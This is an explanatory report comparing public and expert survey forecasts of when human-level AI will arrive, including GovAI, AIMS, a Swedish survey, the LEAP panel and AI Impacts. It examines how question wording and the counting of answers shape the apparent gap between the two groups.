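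| 2068 | 73% | 88% | 69% | 81% |

The means are a better guide here than the medians, because the medians jump from one band to the next and, for 2028, depend on how "don't know" answers are counted. The degree-holders' means were lower by seven percentage points for 2028, four for 2038 and 12 for 2068. With 195 people, chance could move a mean by about four points in either direction, so the 2038 difference may not be real, but the 2068 difference probably is.

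The degree-holders agreed far more with the rest of the public than with AI researchers. Their median estimate for 2028 was 50%, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2019 gave 5% for 2030. So technical education in general did little to close the gap. This is weaker evidence about knowledge of AI in particular, because a degree in civil engineering or a computing degree from the 1980s may have taught little about machine learning.

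### Expecting HLMI soon without welcoming it

GovAI calls the public's forecasts "more optimistic" than the experts', but more respondents expected HLMI to harm humanity in the long run (34%) than to benefit it (27%). Those expecting harm included the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", according to GovAI's *Appendix B*, while 5% chose "extremely good". Another 21% expected a more or less neutral effect, and 18% didn't know.

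The public was also lukewarm about developing HLMI, with 31% in favour and 27% against. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected HLMI decades later than the public did, but were more positive about it. On average, they gave a 27% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 9% chance of an extremely bad one.

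## What have later surveys of the public alone found?

Two surveys asked the public about human-level AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, without asking experts the same questions. Their results look almost opposite. In the United States, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reported a median estimate of five years until the first human-level AI. In Sweden, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found that 71.6% of respondents thought machines would never do all jobs as well as humans.

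| | American survey | Swedish survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–July 2023 | June–October 2024 |
| Sample | 1,099 adults from online panels | 1,026 replies from a random sample of 4,046 adults |
| What has to happen | "human-level AI", undefined | "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans" |
| How people answered | a number of years, "already" or "never" | "will" or "will not", then one of six periods |
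| Main result | median of 5 years, leaving out "never" | 71.6% "will not" |

### The American survey

The American figures come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS). The Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group, started it in 2021 to track what Americans think about AI, especially AI that might have feelings. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combines 3,500 responses from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. Only the second 2023 wave, a one-off supplement, included questions about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, so the predicted dates for these come from 1,099 people.

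The respondents were volunteers from commercial panels. They matched the census closely on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income even before weighting, so the weights made little difference.

Each person guessed how many years away the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence were. The median guesses were two years for AGI (about 2025) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (about 2028).

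These medians exclude people who answered "never" but count "already" as zero years. How these answers are treated can change the median by years. When the main 2023 wave asked about sentient AI in the same format, 20.0% said it already existed and 10.0% said it never would. The median was five years with the "already" answers included, but ten years among people who expected sentient AI in the future. Including the "never" answers as well, as the latest dates, would give a median between five and ten years.

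Excluding the respondents who answered "never" also weakens Pauketat and colleagues' claim that most people expect AI to reach human level or beyond within a few years. If a share $n$ of respondents answered "never", a median of five years among the rest means only that at least $(1-n)/2$ of the whole sample expected human-level AI within five years. With 10% answering "never", that would be at least 45%, which is a lot of people but not necessarily a majority.

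Many of the dates were probably guesses. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that when asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% of respondents said yes, 23.8% said no and 38.0% weren't sure. The question about how many years it would take had no "not sure" option, and 90% gave an answer other than "never". Around half of the respondents must therefore have given a date, or answered "already", for something they had not said was possible. The questions about AGI and human-level AI used the same format, so their medians probably include many guesses too.

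### Why did AGI come before human-level AI?

AGI, as usually understood, could hardly arrive three years before human-level AI. The survey team deliberately left all three terms undefined to learn how people responded to the words themselves.

The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* interprets the order literally, to mean that the median American expects AI to become general first, and to reach human and then superhuman ability soon afterwards. This view is coherent, because a system could handle a very wide range of tasks while doing most of them worse than a person. Many people would have described ChatGPT that way in 2023.

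But it's at least as likely that many respondents had never heard the term AGI and took it to mean something like "AI in general". At the start of the survey, they had read a definition of "robots/AIs" that included "computer programs that solve problems", which had already existed for decades.

The survey may also have led respondents to think that AGI was the lower bar. Before the questions about dates, they rated statements about risk and safety. One statement proposed banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", which implies that some AGI isn't. Another question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause in developing some AI systems, which may have made all three milestones seem closer.

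The medians also don't show that individual people expected AGI to arrive first. Each median excludes people who answered "never" to that question, so the three may describe somewhat different groups. People also tend to guess in round numbers, so human-level AI and superintelligence could share a median of five years because so many respondents typed "5", even if many expected superintelligence later.

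Regular forecasters can also produce an odd order of dates. The Sentience Institute noted that, in December 2023, forecasts on separate Metaculus questions together implied that superintelligence would arrive four years before AGI. The superintelligence date was counted from a weak form of AGI expected in 2026, while the 2032 date for AGI came from a question with a much harder test. These differences in written criteria explain the Metaculus result, but the AIMS respondents had no such criteria.

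The five-year figure for human-level AI is more useful than the two-year figure for AGI, because people who have never read about AI can understand "human-level". In GovAI's 2018 survey, Americans thought HLMI was about as likely as not to arrive by 2028. The AIMS median five years later was also 2028. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the results give no sign that ChatGPT led the public to expect human-level AI sooner.

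### The Swedish survey

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, sociologists at Umeå University, drew a random sample of Swedish adults. They invited people to answer online, sent several reminders, and then posted a paper questionnaire to those who hadn't replied. This method reaches people who would never join an online panel, and it makes the sample better designed than Walsh's, GovAI's or the AIMS one. Its weakness is that only 25.4% responded, and Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that those who didn't may have been less interested in AI.

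Respondents first said whether AI development "will" or "will not" lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only those who chose "will" then said when. The table shows the answers of the 938 people who either chose "will not" or gave a date. The last column, calculated from the one before it, covers only those who gave a date.

| When machines will do all jobs as well as humans | All respondents | Those who expect it |
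|---|---|---|
| In less than 1 year | 0.7% | 2% |
| In 1–5 years | 4.1% | 14% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% | 29% |
| In 11–15 years | 6.7% | 24% |
| In 16–20 years | 3.1% | 11% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 19% |
| Will not happen | 71.6% | – |

According to the paper's abstract, the Swedes projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but its table does not support this. While 28.3% of respondents expected machines to do all jobs, 22.9% expected this within 20 years. Only one in five of those who expected it chose "more than 20 years", and the most common choice was 6–10 years.

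The median among those who expected it is near the start of the 11–15 year band, at about 11 years, or 2035, because the first three rows add up to 13.1 points and half of 28.3 is 14.15. This figure is based on the answers of only about 265 people, and a slightly different sample could easily have put it in the 6–10 year band. The abstract's wording would be right only if "will not happen" counted as more than 20 years away. In that case 77% of Swedes gave an answer beyond 20 years, but nearly all of them did so because they did not expect it at all.

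A large majority of the Swedish public therefore did not expect such machines, while the rest mostly expected them fairly soon, so a single average date would hide the split.

### How firm was the Swedish "never"?

"Never" is the researchers' label for the answer "will not". Respondents had only two options and could not answer "probably not" or "don't know". Someone who saw a 40% chance of machines doing all jobs would reasonably have chosen "will not", as would someone who saw no chance. The 71.6% therefore measures how many people thought it unlikely rather than how many had ruled it out.

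Even on this weaker reading, the contrast with the Americans GovAI surveyed is large. At least three-quarters of them gave HLMI a 70% chance or more by 2068, so a clear majority thought it more likely than not within 50 years.

The Swedes' answers about superintelligence suggest that "all types of jobs" was an especially demanding phrase. More of them expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that could do all jobs as well as humans (28.4%). A superintelligent machine would presumably be at least as good as people at office work or engineering, so some respondents may have been thinking of jobs in which human contact matters, such as nursing, or of physical work that needs a capable robot. They could then expect extremely powerful AI while doubting that machines would ever do every job.

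An earlier question may have encouraged the same answer. When asked whether AI would cause a very large increase in unemployment, 59.1% of respondents had chosen "will not". Machines that can do every job would seem likely to cause such an increase, so people who wanted to be consistent had a reason to choose "will not" again.

Swedish respondents who expected these developments put them in a more sensible order than the AIMS respondents had. Their median estimate put uncontrollable superintelligence about 15 years away, four years later than machines that could do all jobs. The Swedish questions described each development in a sentence instead of using a technical term, which may have helped people tell them apart.

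### Can both results be right?

Much of the contrast between "five years" and "never" comes from comparing a median that leaves out "never" answers with the share of people who gave them. If those answers are excluded from both surveys, the American median is five years and the Swedish median is about 11, a gap of about six years.

But this does not remove the difference. Only 4.8% of the Swedes expected machines to do all jobs within five years. Even if 71.6% of the Americans had answered "never", a median of five years among the rest would mean that at least 14% of the whole American sample expected human-level AI within five years. The Americans could also answer "already", whereas the earliest answer open to the Swedes was "less than 1 year".

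The wording probably explains much of the remaining difference. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their question resembles the one on full automation of labour, for which AI researchers give far later dates than for HLMI, and that this may have made their respondents more sceptical. The American question, by contrast, assumed that human-level AI would arrive, since it asked when the first one "will be created".

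People in the two countries may also really differ in their views, as may people who join online panels and people who don't. Neither team varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the two surveys cannot show how much each one matters. They do rule out simply saying that the public expects human-level AI soon, because whether most people appear to expect it within a few years or not at all can depend on the question.

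### Did the public's expectations change over time?

A survey of the public alone can show which way opinion is moving if the team repeats it with the same questions and recruitment method. The Swedish survey has only one wave, and AIMS asked about AGI and human-level AI only in its 2023 supplement. The Sentience Institute did repeat its questions about sentient AI. Sentience is different from human-level ability, since a machine could do all human work without feeling anything, but the repeated questions are still a useful test of how well such a survey can detect change.

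*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reported that the median estimate of the time until sentient AI fell from ten years in 2021 to five in 2023. The change was not statistically significant, and the paper elsewhere describes it as a drop of three years, which does not match its medians. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* later reported significant changes in the shares answering "already" and "never", and in the median estimate among people who expected sentient AI in the future.

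A change in the answer codes makes these results hard to trust. In 2021, respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", but the 2023 survey swapped the two codes. Someone who typed 0 in 2021 to mean "zero years from now" would be counted as "never" and left out of the median. Someone who typed 0 in 2023 to mean "no chance" would be counted as "already", pulling the median down. Both mistakes would make the public seem to expect sentient AI sooner in 2023 than in 2021, even if nobody had changed their mind.

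The team also asked directly whether any existing AI was sentient, a question that involved no codes. Despite the arrival of ChatGPT, the share who said yes was about the same in 2021 and 2023, at 18.8% in the main 2023 wave. But the average probability that people gave to sentient AI within 100 years rose significantly, to 64.1%. Americans probably did come to see sentient AI as more likely, but it is unclear how much closer they thought it was.

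The next wave, in November and December 2024, shows why a survey has to recruit people the same way each time. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,099 Americans from their usual panels and 1,510 recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. In the usual sample, 17% said sentient AI already existed, close to the 2023 figure, compared with 11% in the Prolific sample. If the team had switched to Prolific in 2024, this belief would have appeared to fall sharply because of a change in who answered.

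The Prolific respondents had much more experience with AI. For example, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. For most of the attitudes the team analysed, differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap, so weighting the Prolific answers on those traits would not have removed it.

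The 2024 wave had no question about when AGI or human-level AI would arrive. The 2026 report still describes the public as expecting them within two to five years, but those figures date from 2023. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that the Sentience Institute ran another wave and a new supplement in 2025.

### Comparing these surveys with experts

Neither survey included experts, so measuring the gap between the public and experts requires an expert forecast from another source. The choice of source can determine the result. The Sentience Institute compared its 2023 medians with that year's AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. The American public's date for human-level AI, 2028, is 19 years earlier. But the researchers were given a strict definition of HLMI, while the public relied on their own understanding of "human-level AI".

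The expert forecast closest to the Swedish question is for full automation of labour, which the same researchers gave a 50% chance of happening by 2116. Most Swedes thought machines would never do all jobs as well as humans, so the public looks more doubtful than the experts. But the minority who expected machines to reach that level gave a median date of about 2035, some 80 years before the researchers' date.

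## Do experts and the public still differ in the same direction?

Two recent projects asked experts and the public identical questions, so their answers can be compared without matching separate surveys. The larger is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the public expected less AI progress than experts on most questions, the opposite of the 2017 and 2018 survey results. But few of these questions are about human-level AI, and on the question closest to that topic, the public still expected slightly more progress than experts did.

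### How the panel works

The institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult. The 339 who completed at least one of the first three surveys were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry workers and 68 economists. This is a broader mix than the published researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, but the breadth seems to have mattered little. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the four groups and found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of them, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Because the groups were small, the tests could have missed some differences.

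About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's main expert lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results hardly changed.

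The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group came from CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for paid research participants, and had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. The institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the group to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. Weighting cannot correct for the earlier participants' practice at forecasting, which most Americans don't have.

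LEAP also requires more effort from respondents than the earlier surveys did. Each question comes with background information, a rule for deciding the outcome and, where possible, the current level of the quantity being forecast. The institute pays rewards for accuracy, using a formula that gives people the highest expected earnings when they report what they really believe. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90. The public's answers are therefore probably more considered than those in GovAI's 2018 survey, but less typical of what Americans think without background information.

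### Where the public expects less

Fourteen questions in the first three surveys have answers that clearly point to more or less AI progress. Most ask about several years, and many ask for a low, a middle and a high estimate, so there are 68 forecasts to compare. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of these forecasts and more in 21%. In the other 9%, the difference was not statistically significant.

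The table shows some of the results. All are medians except the last row, which shows averages.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
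| The same share of drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI has at least as much impact as electricity or cars | 63% | 43% |

The 71% is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the 68 forecasts are not independent. Nine come from the question about drugs and six from the one about self-driving vehicles, and someone who expects few driverless taxis in 2027 will usually expect few in 2030 as well.

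The two groups also overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues measure the difference between them with Cliff's delta. If $X$ is the forecast of a randomly chosen expert and $Y$ that of a randomly chosen member of the public, then

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y).$$

The effect size $\delta$ is 0 when neither group tends to give higher forecasts and 1 when every expert gives a higher forecast than every member of the public. Across the 68 forecasts, scored so that higher means more progress, $\delta$ was 0.16. If there were no ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public 58% of the time.

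Much of the disagreement is about how fast progress could be. For self-driving vehicles in 2030, $\delta$ was 0.12 for the low estimates and 0.35 for the high ones. The median expert saw a one-in-four chance that these vehicles would provide more than 35% of trips, while the median member of the public saw the same chance that they would provide more than 20%.

Careless answers probably don't explain the results. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

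The current levels shown with the questions may explain some of the public's lower answers. Respondents learned, for example, that self-driving vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. A person who knows little about a subject may start from such a figure and raise it only modestly, whereas an expert has other reasons to go much higher. The 2017 and 2018 surveys gave no such starting point. However, the public also gave lower answers when asked whether AI will matter as much as electricity, a question that has no current level.

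Most of the 14 questions are also poor guides to when people expect human-level AI. Eight concern adoption or spending, such as work hours, drug sales, investment and electricity use. Someone could expect very capable machines by 2030 and still think companies and regulators will take decades to make full use of them. But the FrontierMath question is about ability alone, and the public's median was 25 points lower than the experts'.

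### AGI and eight-hour tasks

In the eighth survey, from April to May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

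The AI Impacts definition of HLMI is stricter in that it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's definition is stricter about quality, since the system has to beat very good professionals. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the question as when a commercial system will outperform "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That would be a higher standard of quality, with no limit on cost.

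Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel both gave a median probability of 80% that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

These dates are not directly comparable with the 2042 or 2047 of the AI Impacts surveys, because they leave out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. The overall chance of AGI by a year $t$ is

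$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = P(\text{AGI before 2100}) \times P(\text{AGI by } t \mid \text{AGI before 2100}).$$

For the median expert, the overall chance is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). If it rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

The institute's summary gives no estimate from the public of the probability or date of AGI. Such an estimate would have been the most direct evidence on whether the gap has reversed.

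It does report all three groups' forecasts for a narrower target. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. The superforecasters expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

The groups differed much less about the near future. At the start of the survey, the best system could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The public's forecast implies that task length doubles in about eight months. But their median answers also imply that the next 1.4 or so doublings, from 3 hours to 8, take roughly a decade. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one.

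The public may really expect progress to stall after 2026. Or many people may have chosen a distant year because an eight-hour task sounded very hard, without ever comparing their two answers.

The eighth survey also repeated a question from the first about AI's overall impact by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The table shows the average level each group expected.

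| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels, mainly because experts raised their forecasts and the public hardly did. These experts answered both times, so a change in who took part cannot explain their shift.

Experts were also more positive about AI's effects. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The public was also less positive than researchers in the 2016 and 2018 surveys, even though it then expected faster progress.

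### Other LEAP surveys

The ninth survey, from May to June 2026, asked panelists how likely it is that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The public's lower estimate fits the general pattern, because people who expect weaker AI should also expect less harm from it. It could also mean that the public thinks even powerful AI would cause few disasters.

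The tenth survey, from June to July 2026, helps to separate these two views because it specified how fast respondents should assume AI would progress. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 was slow, and 500,000 if it was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the public and superforecasters expected a smaller difference between the two cases. Since all groups assumed the same AI progress, they disagreed here about its effects, not its speed. Some of the disagreement in the other LEAP surveys may also be about effects.

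There are exceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of when at least three companies with five or fewer employees will each be worth $10 billion. The public's median was 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'.

### The question closest to human-level AI

In the first LEAP survey, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and can do years of research in weeks or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI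 is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. The rapid scenario is therefore much closer to human-level AI than LEAP's questions about taxis or drug sales are.

The public's average answer for rapid progress was 26%, and the experts' was 23%. The margin of error was under one point for each group, so chance can't explain the difference.

The meaning of these percentages is less clear. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the mismatch in a November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Expecting 23% of panelists to choose a scenario doesn't mean giving it a 23% chance,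 just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

A writer known as titotal worked through the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a probability $p$. They expect a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share $b$ to choose it if it doesn't. The share they should expect on average is

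$$s = pa + (1 - p)b.$$

If everyone on the panel will judge correctly, $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0 and $s$ equals $p$. Otherwise $s$ and $p$ usually differ. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share is then 24%. With the same beliefs, they could also reasonably answer 10%, the share they think most likely, or 20%, if they misread the question and gave their own probability.

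The institute scores answers by their squared error, so 24% would be the best answer in this example, but titotal doubted that many people worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. They also said the report's main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal accepted that as a fair point.

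The dispute does not affect the finding that the public expects less progress on most questions. The scenario question is one of the 14, and the public gave the higher answer on it, so leaving it out would slightly raise the 71%. Two other questions also asked about shares of the panel, but titotal thought they were less confusing.

The comparison on the scenario question is more doubtful. Both groups saw the same wording, but experts and the public may have misread it in different ways or trusted the panel to different degrees. Either could explain a gap as small as three points.

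Bouchard's main objection was that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress. People who expected less had to choose "slow" as the closest option, and seeing it presented as the low end may have raised their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Still, the question cannot separate people who expect modest progress from those who expect almost none. If expecting almost none is more common among the public than among experts, as some other LEAP answers suggest, this question would not show it.

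### A second study with the same scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used very similar scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and reported the answers as probabilities. In a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, they asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge to best match AI's capabilities at the end of 2030. The answers still depend partly on how respondents think experts will judge, but not on how they think the panel's votes will split.

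The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, about one in 40 of whom ended up in the sample. They weighted the economists' answers but not the public's, and caution that the results for all the other groups describe only the people they recruited.

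The table shows the average chance that three of the groups gave to each scenario.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Karger and colleagues combined the AI company staff and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts". This group also considered rapid progress the least likely scenario, with the middle half of estimates between 5% and 20%. For slow progress, the middle half ranged from about 17% to 60%, so the experts differed from one another far more than the averages in the table do.

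The public again gave rapid progress a higher chance than economists or superforecasters did, but it also gave slow progress a slightly higher chance than economists did. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61.4%, and the public gave about 59%. Neither of these two groups clearly expects faster progress than the other.

Whether the public expects more or less economic growth than experts depends on which experts the study compares them with. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, the median member of the public 4.5% and the median AI expert 5.3%.

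### Has the gap reversed?

The public in LEAP expects less progress than experts on measurable outcomes, such as maths scores and the use of self-driving cars. This difference is real, because both groups answered the same questions with the same background information. But it cannot show that opinion has reversed since 2018, because nobody asked these questions then.

The scenario questions are the closest match to the earlier surveys' questions about human-level AI. In the 2018 and 2019 surveys, the public put the chance of HLMI within about ten years roughly 50 percentage points higher than researchers did. In the two recent studies, the public's figures for rapid progress by 2030 were 26% and 18%, three to four points above those of LEAP's experts and the economists. The public's figures were therefore still higher, but only slightly.

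Some of this change probably comes from the format. A person with no opinion might give HLMI a 50% chance, but give each scenario about a third when asked to divide 100% among three. This would make the public's answers for rapid progress lower than its earlier answers for HLMI even if nobody had changed their mind. The format does not explain why the experts' figure is higher than the 5% researchers gave in 2019, but that increase fits the move towards earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

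The samples have also changed. Unlike the non-experts in the 2017 and 2018 samples, most of LEAP's public participants had already spent time on forecasting studies, which may have made them wary of predicting sudden change.

Experts now expect human-level AI sooner than they used to. On the most comparable questions, the public still expects it sooner than experts do, but the gap has shrunk to a few points. It is therefore too early to say that the public now expects it later than experts do.

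## How much of the gap comes from the wording of the question and the counting of answers?

The wording of a question or the way answers are counted can create a gap between experts and the public only if it affects one group more than the other. Walsh gave both groups the same questionnaire in 2017, which protects his comparison from most such effects. The 2018 gap is more vulnerable to them because GovAI compared its own survey of the public with a separate survey of researchers. Comparisons with the later American and Swedish surveys have the same weakness.

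### Tasks and occupations

One of the largest wording effects occurs among AI researchers themselves. AI Impacts randomly asks some of them about HLMI, which concerns tasks, and others about full automation of labour, which concerns occupations. The table shows the dates by which they gave each a 50% chance of happening. The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last come from Portfolio.

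| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The original 2016 paper put full automation 122 years away, or about 2138. The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation has shrunk since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. In each of the last three surveys, researchers expected to wait about four times as long for full automation as for HLMI.

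The two forecast dates should be close, with full automation no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. One could object that a job is more than its tasks, since somebody has to decide what to do next and notice when a plan has gone wrong. In the discussion under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a LEAP report co-author said that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. But deciding what to do next is also a task, and it's hard to see why it would take machines another 69 years.

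Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but they point out that the questions differ in more than one word. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and predicted a date for it. After that, they could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI group did not do this exercise. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

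Some respondents may also have thought about jobs disappearing instead of machines becoming able to do them, as Sarma and colleagues did.

A third question in the 2023 survey gives some reason to trust the HLMI date more than the full-automation date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. But the projection ignores any acceleration, and matching humans in one research area is much less than matching them at every task.

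This wording effect mostly cancels out in the 2018 gap, because GovAI's question and the researchers' HLMI question were both about tasks. If GovAI had used the researchers' date for full automation, the gap would have been about 110 years instead of 35. Walsh asked about "most human professions", and his respondents had just judged 70 occupations, yet his AI experts gave the same date as the researchers who were asked about tasks in 2016. Perhaps people give later dates less because a question mentions jobs than because it says "all" and they try to think of the last job humans will do.

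The wording of the question matters most for the Swedish survey, because Fors Connolly and colleagues asked about "all types of jobs". The Swedes look extremely doubtful when compared with the researchers' date for HLMI. The fairer comparison is with researchers who were asked about occupations. Their individual answers appear in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 survey that AI Impacts published.

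About 23% of the Swedes expected machines to do all jobs within 20 years. Among researchers who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation, at least 15% named one within 20 years, and the true share may be higher because 20 is a popular round number. Among those who instead gave the probability of full automation within 20 years, at most about 15% put it above 30%. So the Swedes were roughly as doubtful about the next two decades as researchers who were asked a similar question, or slightly less so. When the question was about tasks, half of the researchers who named a year for a 50% chance put it within 20 years. The Swedish public therefore expects such machines much later than experts if the comparison uses the question about tasks, but at about the same time if it uses the one about full automation.

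### Naming a year or giving a probability

In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked for the probability of HLMI by set years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who were asked for the year at which HLMI would reach a set probability put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues found that the first wording also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

The effect also appears for much narrower questions. Some researchers estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. Others named the year by which that chance would reach 50%, and only about 15% of them chose a year after 2043.

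GovAI asked only for probabilities, while the researchers' forecast combined answers in different formats, which probably made the 2018 gap look smaller than it was. In 2023, using only the researchers' probability answers would have lengthened their forecast by ten years, from 24 to 34. Researchers expected longer waits in 2016, so a proportional effect that year would be nearly 20 years.

Adamczewski's figures allow a more direct comparison. The table shows GovAI's answers beside those of the 2023 researchers who also gave probabilities for particular years.

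| Years ahead | Public 2018, median | Public 2018, mean | Researchers 2023, median | Researchers 2023, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 54% | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 35% |
| 40 | not asked | not asked | 50% | 55% |
| 50 | 88% | 80% | not asked | not asked |

These are people's own answers, before any curve fitting. The researchers answered five years after the public did, when ChatGPT had already led them to expect HLMI sooner, but they still gave it a far lower chance of arriving within ten years. Their stricter definition of HLMI explains part of the difference, but the question format explains none of it.

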